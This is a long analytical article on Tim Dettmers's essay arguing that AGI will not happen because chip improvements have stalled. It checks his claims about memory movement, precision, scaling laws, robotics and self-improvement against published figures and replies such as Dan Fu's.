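# Tim Dettmers's "Why AGI Will Not Happen": the argument from hardware and physical limits

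## The essay, its author and what he means by AGI

Tim Dettmers published the essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* on his blog on 10 December 2025. He is a computer scientist who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and does research at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do any thinking work a person can. Superintelligence means AI far beyond the best humans, and many people expect it to arise once AI starts improving itself. Dettmers thinks neither is coming, mainly for physical reasons. He argues that the chips AI runs on have almost stopped getting better, and that without better chips each further step in AI will soon require more resources than anyone can supply.

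### From quantization to coding agents

Dettmers became known for fitting large AI models onto small amounts of hardware. A language model is in essence a long list of numbers, its weights (or parameters), and a chip normally has to hold them all in memory to run it. At the usual 16 bits per weight, a model with 65 billion weights takes up 130 gigabytes. Quantization shrinks a model by storing its weights at fewer bits. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) stored a model of this size at 4 bits per weight, about 33 gigabytes, and could then fine-tune it (train it further for a particular use) on one chip with 48 gigabytes of memory. They froze the compressed weights and trained only a small set of extra ones. The result did as well as ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning. Dettmers built his methods into a software library, bitsandbytes, which reached millions of downloads a month.

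In August 2024 he gave the subject up and moved to coding agents, programs in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Dettmers (2026) writes that he moved because quantization and other efficiency research had reached diminishing returns, and because he did not believe that chatbots would deliver the productivity gains people needed. In the essay, he extends the first reason from his specialty to computing as a whole.

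Dettmers's essay grew partly out of a Twitter thread in which he suggested that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau in AI progress. Many readers replied that he was too pessimistic and that scaling plainly worked. Unlike Dettmers, Tunguz (2025), in *The Scaling Wall Was A Mirage*, an investor's blog post from that November, took Google's latest model, Gemini 3, as proof that scaling was intact. Dettmers aims the essay mainly at the San Francisco Bay Area, the rationalist community (a movement concerned with clear reasoning and, often, with the dangers of AI) and effective altruism (a movement for doing good by calculation, which he says began in Oxford). He writes that people in these circles treat computing as an abstract idea and repeat one another's mistakes. He names no forecaster and addresses no particular forecast, so readers have to work out whose version of the argument he means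 to refute.

A month later, in a post of 13 January 2026 titled *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?*, Dettmers said that an AI model had produced more than 95 per cent of the text of both the essay and the post. He had talked into a microphone while doing other things, turned the transcript into a draft, had a model restyle the draft in his own voice, and then edited it. He also advised that agents should write more than 90 per cent of all code and text.

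Dettmers doubts that AGI will happen, but he finds AI useful and is specific about where it helps. Agents let him draft a four-page grant proposal in an hour and a half, while an email system he spent over 100 hours on turned out slower than plain Gmail. By September 2026 he had become more enthusiastic. In *dlab Open Source Week*, Dettmers (2026) says that research projects that once took a year now take weeks or days. He describes asking an agent to choose and work on a new problem in bioinformatics, a field he does not know. In about two hours it had built and tested the best heuristic method in the literature and found faults in the data researchers use to judge such methods, though it did not beat the best known results.

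### The hardware terms

AI models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed to draw images. A GPU contains thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. This suits neural networks, which mostly multiply and add huge tables of numbers. *Compute* is the amount of this arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, speculatively estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

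*Memory bandwidth* is how many bytes a second a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units, and it often limits how fast a model runs. To produce each new token (a word or piece of a word), the chip has to read all of a standard model's weights. A chip that moves 1,000 gigabytes a second can read the weights of the 33-gigabyte model above about thirty times a second, so a single user gets about thirty tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic is. Serving many users at once is much more efficient, since one reading of the weights can serve them all.

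*Precision* is the number of bits that store each number. Lower precision reduces the data to be moved and speeds up arithmetic, but it rounds numbers more coarsely. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training*, a format that can hold 3 and 4 but nothing between them rounds 3.2 to 3, and such errors accumulate over a long training run. *Price-performance* is how many operations per second a dollar of hardware buys. If it doubles, a laboratory can double its compute on the same budget. Much of Dettmers's case depends on the claim that price-performance has stopped rising.

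### The argument in outline

The essay moves around a good deal, but its premises form a chain:

1. Computing is physical. A chip has to bring data to its arithmetic units, and as transistors shrink, moving data grows more expensive relative to the arithmetic.
2. In every field, steady (linear) progress takes exponentially growing resources.
3. Better GPUs used to supply that growth at roughly steady cost. Their performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and the one-off features that chipmakers have added since, such as lower precision, are almost used up.
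4. Scaling up models therefore now means exponentially rising costs, and it becomes physically infeasible within one or two years of the essay.
5. Better design offers no escape, because the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, is already close to the physical optimum.
6. An AI that tried to improve itself would meet the same limits, so there will be no runaway growth into superintelligence.
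7. True AGI would also have to do physical work, and robots will have only a limited effect there, because the data for training them costs too much and the tasks still open to them are worth little.

Only the last premise depends on how one defines AGI.

### Physical work

Dettmers complains that when he asks people in the Bay Area what AGI is, they leave out physical tasks and ignore the resources it would need. He defines AGI as a system that can do everything humans do, including useful work in the physical world, which he calls the largest economic sector. Most forecasters mean only cognitive work. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave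 a definition or a test. It also weighs evidence from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model must explore unfamiliar environments and infer the goal without written instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software around it and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. These scores are strong evidence about reasoning but almost none about the ability to do physical work.

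Dettmers's argument about robotics has three parts. First, factories have already automated with specialized machines that a general-purpose robot could not match for speed or precision, and China even has "dark" factories that run without people. Second, robots have to learn to work outside such controlled settings. Dettmers holds that robot learning follows scaling laws (measured formulas relating a model's error to its data and compute) much like those for language models, but that physical-world data is too expensive to collect and the details of the world are too complicated. Third, the remaining jobs are hardly worth automating, such as folding laundry, stitching sleeves to a T-shirt, and unloading a dishwasher, which takes him two minutes.

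The point about data is the stronger one. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but to collect most robot data, somebody has to operate a machine or film a person at work. Progress in reasoning about physical tasks may reduce that problem but does not remove it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the group's research, the best score on a test about assembling IKEA furniture rose from 28 to 80 per cent in the ten months to September 2026. But the test consists of questions about 60 photographs and did not require models to assemble anything.

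The claim about low value is much weaker, and it fits poorly with the rest of the essay. If physical work is the largest sector of the economy, and factories have already automated, then a great deal of paid physical work must happen outside factories. Dettmers's household examples are a poor sample of that work. The day after publication, a reader, Dirk Bruere, objected in the comments on *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that there is also dementia and elder care. Bruere gave no figures, but lifting, washing and dressing a frail person takes hours every day, and keeping someone with dementia safe can take all night. Families and governments pay for this work, or relatives give up paid jobs to do it. A machine that safely did even part of it would be worth far more than one that saved two minutes at the dishwasher. Sleeve-stitching is a weak example for a similar reason. If automating it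 is unprofitable, that may only be because robots cost more than low-paid workers, and cheaper robots would change that.

Elder care shows that the obstacle to such robots is difficulty and cost. Both matter less when a task is valuable, because its value justifies spending more on data. Elder care does not show that such robots are near, since homes are cluttered, every patient differs, and a mistake can break a hip.

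If AGI means cognitive work only, the robotics argument is irrelevant, because an AI that could do any job done at a computer would count even if it could do no physical work. The conclusion would then rest only on the premises about chips, costs and self-improvement. Dettmers blurs this in his summary when he says that AGI "as commonly conceived" will not happen, since by his own account the common conception leaves out physical work.

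### Adoption and the laboratories' hardware

Dettmers also makes an economic argument that holds even if AGI is possible, as long as the best models stop extending their lead. He says American companies bet that whoever builds the best model will take the market, while China cares more about getting AI into use everywhere, subsidizes applications, and accepts models that are good enough. He thinks the Chinese approach will win because a slightly better model adds little to productivity. AI that served only programmers would also have a limited effect, he argues, since more software is of little use where existing software already does the job. He appeared on the MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) with Dan Fu, a GPU software specialist at UC San Diego and the company Together AI who had published an essay in reply. The episode's outline lists usefulness and adoption as the point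 on which the two converged.

From this Dettmers draws a warning for the frontier labs, the companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable models. He considers their spending on data centres reasonable for now, given how fast the use of AI is growing. But if scaling slows, he sees three ways in which the hardware could quickly lose value and become a liability:

- Research and software could improve models more than extra hardware does. He points to the small Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and says that he preferred Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for coding.
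- Others could learn to run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, as cheaply as the labs run theirs. At present a large model is cheap to serve only across many GPUs and with many users to keep them busy. Dettmers believes that better software could give a model of about 300 billion parameters the same efficiency at a smaller scale.
- Customers could move to other chips, such as Huawei's Ascend, which he considers good enough for running models.

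Dettmers has since worked on the second of these himself. In September 2026 he reported that his lab's software could run a 125-billion-parameter model on a single desktop GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, and a 550-billion-parameter model on a computer with 128 gigabytes. In another test, his lab stored a smaller model at 1.5 bits per weight and still got high-quality output. At that precision, 125 billion weights would take up about 23 gigabytes. This shows that large models can run on modest machines, but it is less clear whether they can match the labs' cost per token, and he gives no comparison.

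The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones depends on the measure. On its main index, which merges many benchmarks, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January 2026, up slightly from its October 2025 estimate of about three. The lag amounted to 8 points, roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. In hacking skills, Epoch put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute had earlier found four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Even a ten-month lag leaves Dettmers's "good enough" strategy plausible.

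The record on small companies is mixed. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about a sixteenth of the compute used for GPT-5 and came within 5 points of it on the same index, which supports Dettmers. But Moonshot did not stay small. Its Kimi K3 of July 2026 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model yet, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Even at 1.5 bits per weight, it would take up more than 500 gigabytes, far too much for a desktop machine.

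The hardware had also not become a liability by mid-2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release in 2023, and that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. While that lasts, even a lab that loses its lead can keep its chips in use. Dettmers's warning applied only if scaling slowed, so strong demand does not refute it. But strong demand does make one of his three routes look less threatening, because cheap open-weight models also need chips, and need more of them as more people use the models.

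## Dettmers's case: memory movement, diminishing returns and exhausted chip improvements

### Moving data costs more than arithmetic

Dettmers begins by arguing that useful computation requires bringing distant data to one place and combining it there, and that shrinking transistors improves the combining more than the movement. His example is the cache, the on-chip memory that holds data a processor is likely to need soon. Chips have several levels of cache, all made with the same technology, and the larger ones are slower because their contents are farther from the circuits that do the arithmetic.

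Published energy figures support him. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts a 16-bit operation at about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and a read from main memory at about 5 picojoules per bit. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes about 500 times as much energy as calculating with it. Within the chip, too, reading from more distant memory takes more energy. In *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally put the energy for reading a word of data at 5 picojoules from a few kilobytes of nearby memory, 50 from megabytes elsewhere on the chip, and 640 from gigabytes off the chip.

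Shrinking transistors has also widened the gap, mostly as Dettmers describes. Reading notes by kevins981 (2021), *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*, on a paper about Google's AI chips, list the energy savings between the 45 and 7 nanometre chip generations. Energy efficiency improved 2.4 to 4.3 times for adders, but only 1.3 to 2.4 times for on-chip memory and less than twofold for wires. Main memory was the exception, improving 6.3 times thanks to HBM, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. So engineers can reduce the energy needed to move data by shortening the distance, even when smaller transistors help little.

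Dettmers also writes that the cost of moving data grows with the square of distance. That is true of the delay in a plain wire, because resistance and capacitance both grow with length and the delay depends on their product. But *The Future of Wires* (Ho, Mai and Horowitz, 2001) explains that designers break long wires into segments joined by small amplifiers called repeaters. Delay then grows in proportion to length, although the repeaters take up chip area and use power. Energy also grows roughly in proportion to length, and Dally puts it at 0.1 picojoules per bit per millimetre. The square law therefore overstates a real problem.

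He also overstates his case when he says that arithmetic units now take up a trivial share of a chip. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu guess that at least a third of the circuitry in Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, is used for 16-bit arithmetic.

### A worked example

The H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and read 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory. A program therefore has to perform about 295 operations for every byte it reads to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy.

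Suppose the chip runs a model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, for one user. The weights take up 70 gigabytes, which the chip can read at most 48 times a second, so the user gets at most 48 tokens a second. Each one-byte weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the chip does two operations per byte instead of 295 and runs at under 1 per cent of its peak speed.

One reading of the weights can serve several users, so serving about 148 users at once would keep the arithmetic units fully busy. In *How fast can an LLM go?*, Finn calculates 295 users for 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast.

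A single chip runs out of memory long before that. The model also keeps a key-value cache for each user, which stores intermediate results about every earlier token. Kyi, in *Framing LLM Inference*, calculates that a 70-billion-weight model needs about 1.34 gigabytes of cache for a prompt of 4,096 tokens. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so after the weights there is room for seven such users, who together get nearly 300 tokens a second. Two H100s sharing one copy of the weights have room for 67 users and could produce about 2,800 tokens a second, more than nine times as many, ignoring the time the chips spend communicating. This is why Dettmers thinks large models are cheap to serve only across many chips and for many users.

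Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. They expect the gap to keep widening.

But this concerns generating text. When a model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens at once and reuses each weight many times, so arithmetic is often the limit. The same is true of training, which consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. Dettmers calls arithmetic capacity "useless FLOPS" if memory cannot supply data fast enough to use it, and that is nearly right for a chatbot with one user. It is a much weaker objection to training bigger models, which he says will soon become infeasible.

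### Is the transformer close to optimal?

Dettmers applies the same reasoning to model design. A transformer alternates between two kinds of layer, the multilayer perceptron and attention. The multilayer perceptron processes each token separately, which is local computation. Attention lets each token draw on information from the tokens before it, which brings distant information to where it is needed. Dettmers thinks any useful system has to do both and that the transformer does both in about the simplest possible way, so he concludes that it is close to physically optimal. He finds some of the ongoing research into better attention promising but expects diminishing returns.

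He offers no proof of this. A proof would need the minimum resources a given task requires and a measure of how close the transformer comes to that minimum, and the essay has neither. How a model generates its output also matters. Ma and Patterson describe diffusion, a method that drafts a whole output in one step and then refines it over several passes. It needs more arithmetic, which chips have to spare, but puts no extra strain on memory. Two methods can therefore use the same chip very differently, so we cannot tell which is best from the chip alone. This does not mean that diffusion models are better at language.

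Dettmers supports the idea of a physical limit with an analogy to primate brains. He says that a primate's food supply predicts its number of neurons almost exactly, and that human brains cannot grow further because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support two larger brains. Even if the biology is right, the analogy applies poorly to AI because a data centre can draw on several power stations, while a pregnant woman has only one digestive system. In a comment on the essay, a reader named Jeff Brower drew nearly the opposite lesson from the brain, noting that it runs on about 40 watts while leading AI systems use megawatts. If a few tens of watts are enough for human intelligence, today's chips are far from any general physical limit on thought, though getting closer may require a very different kind of machine.

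### Linear progress needs exponential resources

Even a well-designed model needs more compute to improve, and measurements support Dettmers on this point. A common form of scaling law gives a language model's error in predicting the next token as AN^−α + BD^−β + E. N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, E is the error that scaling can't remove, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to real training runs.

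As a simplified example, suppose error falls as compute to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the error by 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent, and another tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by 11 per cent again. Halving the error takes about a million times the compute. Unless compute got cheaper, a laboratory whose first training run cost $100 million would pay $1 billion for the next 11 per cent cut and $10 billion for the one after. On Dettmers's account, better GPUs used to offset this growth in cost, so if they stop improving, laboratories would have to pay the full increase.

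Such a law holds only for a fixed training method, and better methods can reach the same error with less compute. Prediction error is also only a proxy for usefulness. It is a good proxy on simple tests. *The case for 4-bit precision* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2022) reports a correlation of −0.94 between error and average accuracy on four language tests. But nobody can tell from an 11 per cent cut in error whether a model will be able to finish a day's programming, and a small cut might make a model much more useful.

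Dettmers applies the principle to every field, but his evidence for this broader claim is much weaker. He says studies have found the pattern in all kinds of fields but cites none. He describes physics, where experiments costing billions have not explained dark matter, and reports a conversation with a theoretical physicist who regards current theory as either small refinements or made-up problems. He adds that new ideas in a mature field overlap with old ones, so each contributes less. These claims may be true, but the physics examples show only that a field can get harder. They contain no unit of progress and, unlike the scaling law, no exponent, so they cannot show that progress was linear or that the resources it required grew exponentially.

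### The one-off chip features

Dettmers gives no figures for his claim that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018, which is a matter for the measured record of chip prices and speeds. He does list the features that he says chipmakers have added since, each of which works only once:

- **16-bit arithmetic** halved the data to be moved compared with 32-bit numbers and made multiplication cheaper still. Google's version, BF16, keeps the range of a 32-bit number and gives up some of its digits. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, recalls that it saved multiplier hardware and let models train on different chips with the same results.
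- **Tensor Cores** multiply small matrices in a single instruction. In Dally's figures, fetching an instruction and its data takes about twenty times as much energy as one 16-bit multiply-and-add, but only about a fifth as much as a matrix instruction, because that one does so much more work.
- **HBM** stacks memory chips beside the processor and connects them with thousands of short wires, which gives much higher bandwidth.
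- **TMA**, the Tensor Memory Accelerator, copies blocks of data between main memory and on-chip memory in the background, so the rest of the chip can get on with arithmetic.
- **8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic** each roughly doubled peak speed again and halved the data.

The dates do not quite fit, because Nvidia's V100, from 2017, already had 16-bit arithmetic, Tensor Cores and HBM, so half the list was in place before the supposed peak. HBM is also a poor example of a one-time improvement. By Ma and Patterson's figures, one stack delivered 307 gigabytes a second in 2016 and delivers 2,048 in the 2026 generation. However, a given amount of HBM bandwidth cost 1.35 times as much in 2025 as in 2023, which helps Dettmers's case because his claim is about performance per dollar.

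Numerical precision best fits Dettmers's description of exhausted chip improvements. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before a number is a single bit.

### How many bits are enough?

Dettmers says his own research shows that there is little left to gain from lowering precision. He and Zettlemoyer tested how to get the most accuracy from a fixed amount of memory. For example, a model with 30 billion weights at 8 bits takes up the same space as one with 60 billion at 4 bits, and they wanted to know which is more accurate. They ran more than 35,000 experiments on models with between 19 million and 176 billion weights, storing the weights at 3 to 8 bits and comparing the results with ordinary 16-bit models. Accuracy for a given amount of memory rose as they went from 16 bits down to 4, then fell at 3. This pattern held at almost every model size, and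 4 bits was nearly always best. In two of the model families, the largest models did little better than chance at 3 bits.

They also found that splitting the weights into small blocks, each with its own scale, helps because an unusually large weight then spoils the rounding only within its block. Going from blocks of 1,024 weights to blocks of 64 added about a quarter of a bit per weight and improved accuracy almost as much as a whole extra bit. According to the essay, hardware makers have since adopted such formats.

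The paper is more cautious than the essay. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer tested methods that round a finished model's weights without using any data. GPTQ, a method that uses data, did better at 2 bits than those methods did at 3, and they called work below 4 bits a promising direction. They also warned that their results on speed apply only when a chip serves few users at once. The later 1.5-bit result from Dettmers's own lab suggests that 4 bits is not the limit for storage.

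Training at low precision is a different problem. For *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, who thank Dettmers for his comments, trained 465 small models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits. They found that a model trained at low precision behaves like a smaller model trained at high precision. With N weights and P bits, its effective size is N(1 − e^(−P/γ))³, where γ is a fitted constant. Each bit removed reduces training compute by about the same amount, but shrinks the effective model by more than the previous bit did. The best balance was 7 to 8 bits, regardless of the compute budget. Below 4 bits, a model would have to be more than four times as large to make up the loss.

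A further result is that when a model is compressed after training, rounding harms it more the more data it has learned from for its size, and eventually extra training makes the compressed model worse. A parallel study by Ouyang and colleagues found the same weakness in fully trained models, according to *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024). This matters in practice because developers now train small models on far more data than the classic scaling laws recommend.

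Kumar and colleagues tested their formula only on models of up to 1.7 billion weights, all of one design, and fitted it to whole-number formats. AI chips mostly train with floating-point formats, which space their values unevenly. *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (2025) reports that the formula fits floating-point formats poorly and that later researchers had to extend it. The exact optimal precision could therefore differ from Kumar's estimate, but another eightfold gain from lowering precision would still be surprising.

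Several researchers' estimates and proposals contradict the claim that only trivial improvements to chips remain. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that present technology could allow chips about 200 times as energy-efficient as those of 2023, with a wide margin of error. Their estimate counts the energy lost in wires and assumes 4-bit arithmetic. Dally also saw "several orders of magnitude left", though he said the gains were getting harder. On memory, Ma and Patterson propose stacking flash chips the way HBM stacks ordinary memory, which would give about ten times the capacity at similar bandwidth. They also propose placing arithmetic directly above or below the memory. None of this guarantees lower costs, since a more efficient chip can still be more expensive.

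### The deadlines

Dettmers still expects HBM to improve and new ways of packaging chips to lower costs. He thinks engineers can also improve whole racks, cabinets in which many GPUs work as one machine, mainly by moving key-value caches more efficiently. He expects rack-level and data-centre-level improvements to run out in 2026 or 2027.

For scaling as a whole, his "maybe one, maybe two more years" puts the end between December 2026 and December 2027.

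These dates are best read as an expert's forecast, because the essay does not derive them. An exponentially growing need for resources must eventually exceed the supply, but calculating when requires a starting level, a growth rate and a limit, such as the electricity or number of chips available, and Dettmers gives none of these. The dates could be wrong by several years without affecting the rest of his argument.

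### Would a self-improving AI run away?

Dettmers applies the same principle to an AI that keeps improving itself. Even a very clever AI would need exponentially more resources to keep progressing. It could put this off for a while by turning to new problems, but those would soon show diminishing returns too. He concludes that such an AI would fill gaps in what is already possible but not extend it. He thinks it could do little to improve the transformer or the software that runs large models, because both are nearly optimal, and that it could not speed up the development, manufacture and testing of HBM.

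The usual answer is that diminishing returns slow progress only if they outpace the growth in research effort. Suppose an AI needs 12 months for one step of progress. Each further step takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, but each step also doubles the research the AI can do in a month. The second step then takes nine months and the third less than seven. As Dettmers says, steady progress here needs exponentially growing resources, but progress speeds up because the resources grow faster than the need for them. If each step took three times as much research as the last, the second would take 18 months and the third 27, and progress would keep slowing.

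So his general principle cannot settle the matter, which depends on how quickly research gets harder and how much each improvement adds to the ability to do research. If each improvement added a fixed amount to that ability instead of doubling it, progress would soon slow even in the favourable case.

His remarks about particular bottlenecks are more useful than the principle. A thousand copies of a very capable AI might design a better memory chip in a week, but a factory would still have to make and test it. Better software needs no factory, but researchers usually have to test new training methods on real chips, and extra AI researchers would have to share those chips. How far a feedback loop could go on existing hardware therefore depends on how much of AI research is thinking rather than waiting for experiments to finish.

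## Have AI chips stopped improving?

A week after Dettmers published his essay, Dan Fu replied with the essay *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu writes kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU. He helped create FlashAttention, which computes attention in blocks small enough to stay in on-chip memory. This gives the same result without writing a large table of intermediate numbers to main memory and reading it back. Like Dettmers, Fu has worked on the problem of data movement, and he accepts that the physical constraints are real.

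Fu disagrees with Dettmers about how close AI is to physical limits. According to a summary by his employer, Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu argues that leading training runs often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' peak arithmetic speed, and that inference (running a finished model) often uses less than 10 per cent. Training in 4-bit arithmetic would add to the possible gains. He also calls today's models a lagging indicator, because laboratories trained them on older chips and the effect of clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest GPUs had yet to appear. He expects better joint design of software and hardware to yield another tenfold improvement. Together AI sells access to models running on its GPUs, so Fu has both first-hand knowledge of this kind of efficiency and a commercial interest in it.

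Dettmers and Fu agreed on much besides adoption when they debated on the MAD Podcast in January 2026. Both rely on coding agents, and Fu said agents could already help with GPU kernels, which he considers about the hardest programming there is. But they disagreed about how much more performance engineers can get out of the hardware.

### Checking the 20 per cent

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model, one of Fu's examples, for anyone to check his figure. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Training needs about six operations per weight per token: a multiplication and an addition to make the prediction, and roughly four more to work out how to adjust the weight. The total is

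6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That works out to 343 trillion operations a second per chip over 9.6 billion GPU-seconds. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. For this kind of arithmetic, both chips peak at 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. V3's training reached about 35 per cent of the 16-bit peak, or 17 per cent of the 8-bit peak. A similar calculation in Baobao Algorithm Notes' *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?* gives about 37 per cent, evidently of the 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic at 8 bits, so 17 per cent is the fairer figure, which supports Fu's estimate.

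No chip runs at 100 per cent of its peak in practice, however. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* fitted a model of inference to 111 test runs and found that chips reached about 65 per cent of their peak in stages where arithmetic was the bottleneck. If DeepSeek could do as well in training at 8 bits, it would get 3.8 times as much work from the same chips. If the model learned just as well with 4-bit arithmetic, switching to it at twice the speed would raise that to about 7.5 times, not far from Fu's tenfold.

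But laboratories can get this gain only once, as with the chip features on Dettmers's list. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, a 7.5-fold gain would cover about 15 months of growth.

Fu's point about newer clusters is correct but is a weaker reply to Dettmers. A laboratory that ran 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips for three months at 35 per cent of their 16-bit peak would perform about 7 × 10²⁶ operations, ten times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. But the chips alone would cost nearly $4 billion, and Dettmers's complaint is that progress now has to come from spending more.

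### Waiting for memory or waiting for software

Low utilization can mean that better software would help, or that the chip is waiting for data from memory. In the earlier example of an H100 serving a single user, the memory was already running at full speed, so a better kernel could not have helped. Telling the two cases apart requires checking whether the memory is also idle.

In the same fit to test runs, Epoch AI found that chips achieved only about 30 per cent of their rated memory bandwidth. This supports Fu, though not entirely, because the figure also includes the effect of time spent sending data between GPUs, which is another form of the problem Dettmers describes.

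SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, which draw on the chip research firm's own speed tests, give a clearer example. A server with eight B200 chips can read 64,000 gigabytes a second. GLM-5, an open-weight model from Z.ai, needs to read about 21 gigabytes per token at 4 bits, so one user could in theory get about 3,000 tokens a second. Real servers are far slower because they spend most of their time launching and synchronizing many separate kernels, not because they lack bandwidth. Fu is working on this problem with "mega-kernels", which merge many kernels into one.

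Software can also put idle arithmetic units to use. A server can read one user's prompt, which mostly needs arithmetic, while it writes another's reply, which mostly needs memory. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single reading of its weights. Epoch AI estimates that this triples generation speed when memory is the bottleneck, and makes the whole job 1.6 to 2 times as fast.

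With enough users, these methods can remove the memory bottleneck. Epoch AI modelled a rack of 72 Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) running Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights. The rack takes 0.87 milliseconds to read all the weights once. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and replies of 1,000, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 870 simultaneous users. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, that happens at about 130 users.

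Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, goes further than Fu. In *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, a Sequoia Capital podcast episode, he argues that designing models, kernels and chips together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one. That would take nearly seven doublings, and they would all have to work together. Such tailoring can also make a model harder to run on other chips. Patel notes that DeepSeek designed its model to suit one generation of Nvidia chips, and that it runs poorly on Google's.

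### Four bits in use

By 2026, running large models at 4 bits was no longer experimental. Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6 assumes 4-bit weights with 8-bit attention, and SemiAnalysis's figures for GLM-5 use Nvidia's 4-bit format. This supports Dettmers's argument as much as Fu's, because a company that already serves its models at 4 bits has little room to reduce precision further.

Training has more left to gain from lower precision, and Thinking Machines Lab has worked on doing all of it in 4 bits. The size of the gain is uncertain. Kumar and colleagues' small models trained best at 7 to 8 bits, which suggests that a laboratory training in 4 bits would have to use part of the extra speed to make up for lost accuracy.

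### Five generations at the same precision

The easiest way to test Dettmers's claim that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018 is to compare chips at the same precision. Nvidia's 2017 V100 already had Tensor Cores and HBM, so their introduction can't explain later gains at 16 bits. The speeds below are Nvidia's published peaks, and the B200 is the version used in GB200 systems. The H100 price is Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, and the A100 and B200 prices are calculated from Epoch's figures for performance per dollar. The V100 price is a launch price of roughly $10,000, adjusted for inflation.

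| Chip | 16-bit operations (trillion a second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Power (watts) | Price (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 0.9 | 300 | about 13,000 |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 2.0 | 400 | about 13,000 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 3.35 | 700 | 26,000 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,500 | 8 | 1,200 | about 37,000 |
| Rubin (2026) | about 4,000 | 22 | 1,800–2,300 | no public price |

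Taken literally, the claim that AI chips peaked in 2018 is wrong. The B200 is 20 times as fast as the V100 at 16-bit arithmetic. Some of that gain comes from joining two pieces of silicon, each about as large as the whole V100, and drawing four times the power. But the B200 also does about ten times as much arithmetic per square millimetre, seven times as much per dollar and five times as much per watt. Much of this improvement comes from smaller transistors, as the B200 has about 208 billion of them, compared with the V100's 21 billion.

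Dettmers's claim fits the newest chips better. The B200 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 at 16 bits, but mostly because it has twice the silicon. The gain is only about 1.3-fold per square millimetre, 1.5-fold per watt and 1.75-fold per dollar. Rubin is about 1.6 times as fast as the B200 and needs 1.5 to 1.9 times the power, so its efficiency at 16 bits has hardly changed. Nvidia put its effort into 4-bit arithmetic and memory instead. General-purpose improvement did slow down, but several years later than Dettmers says.

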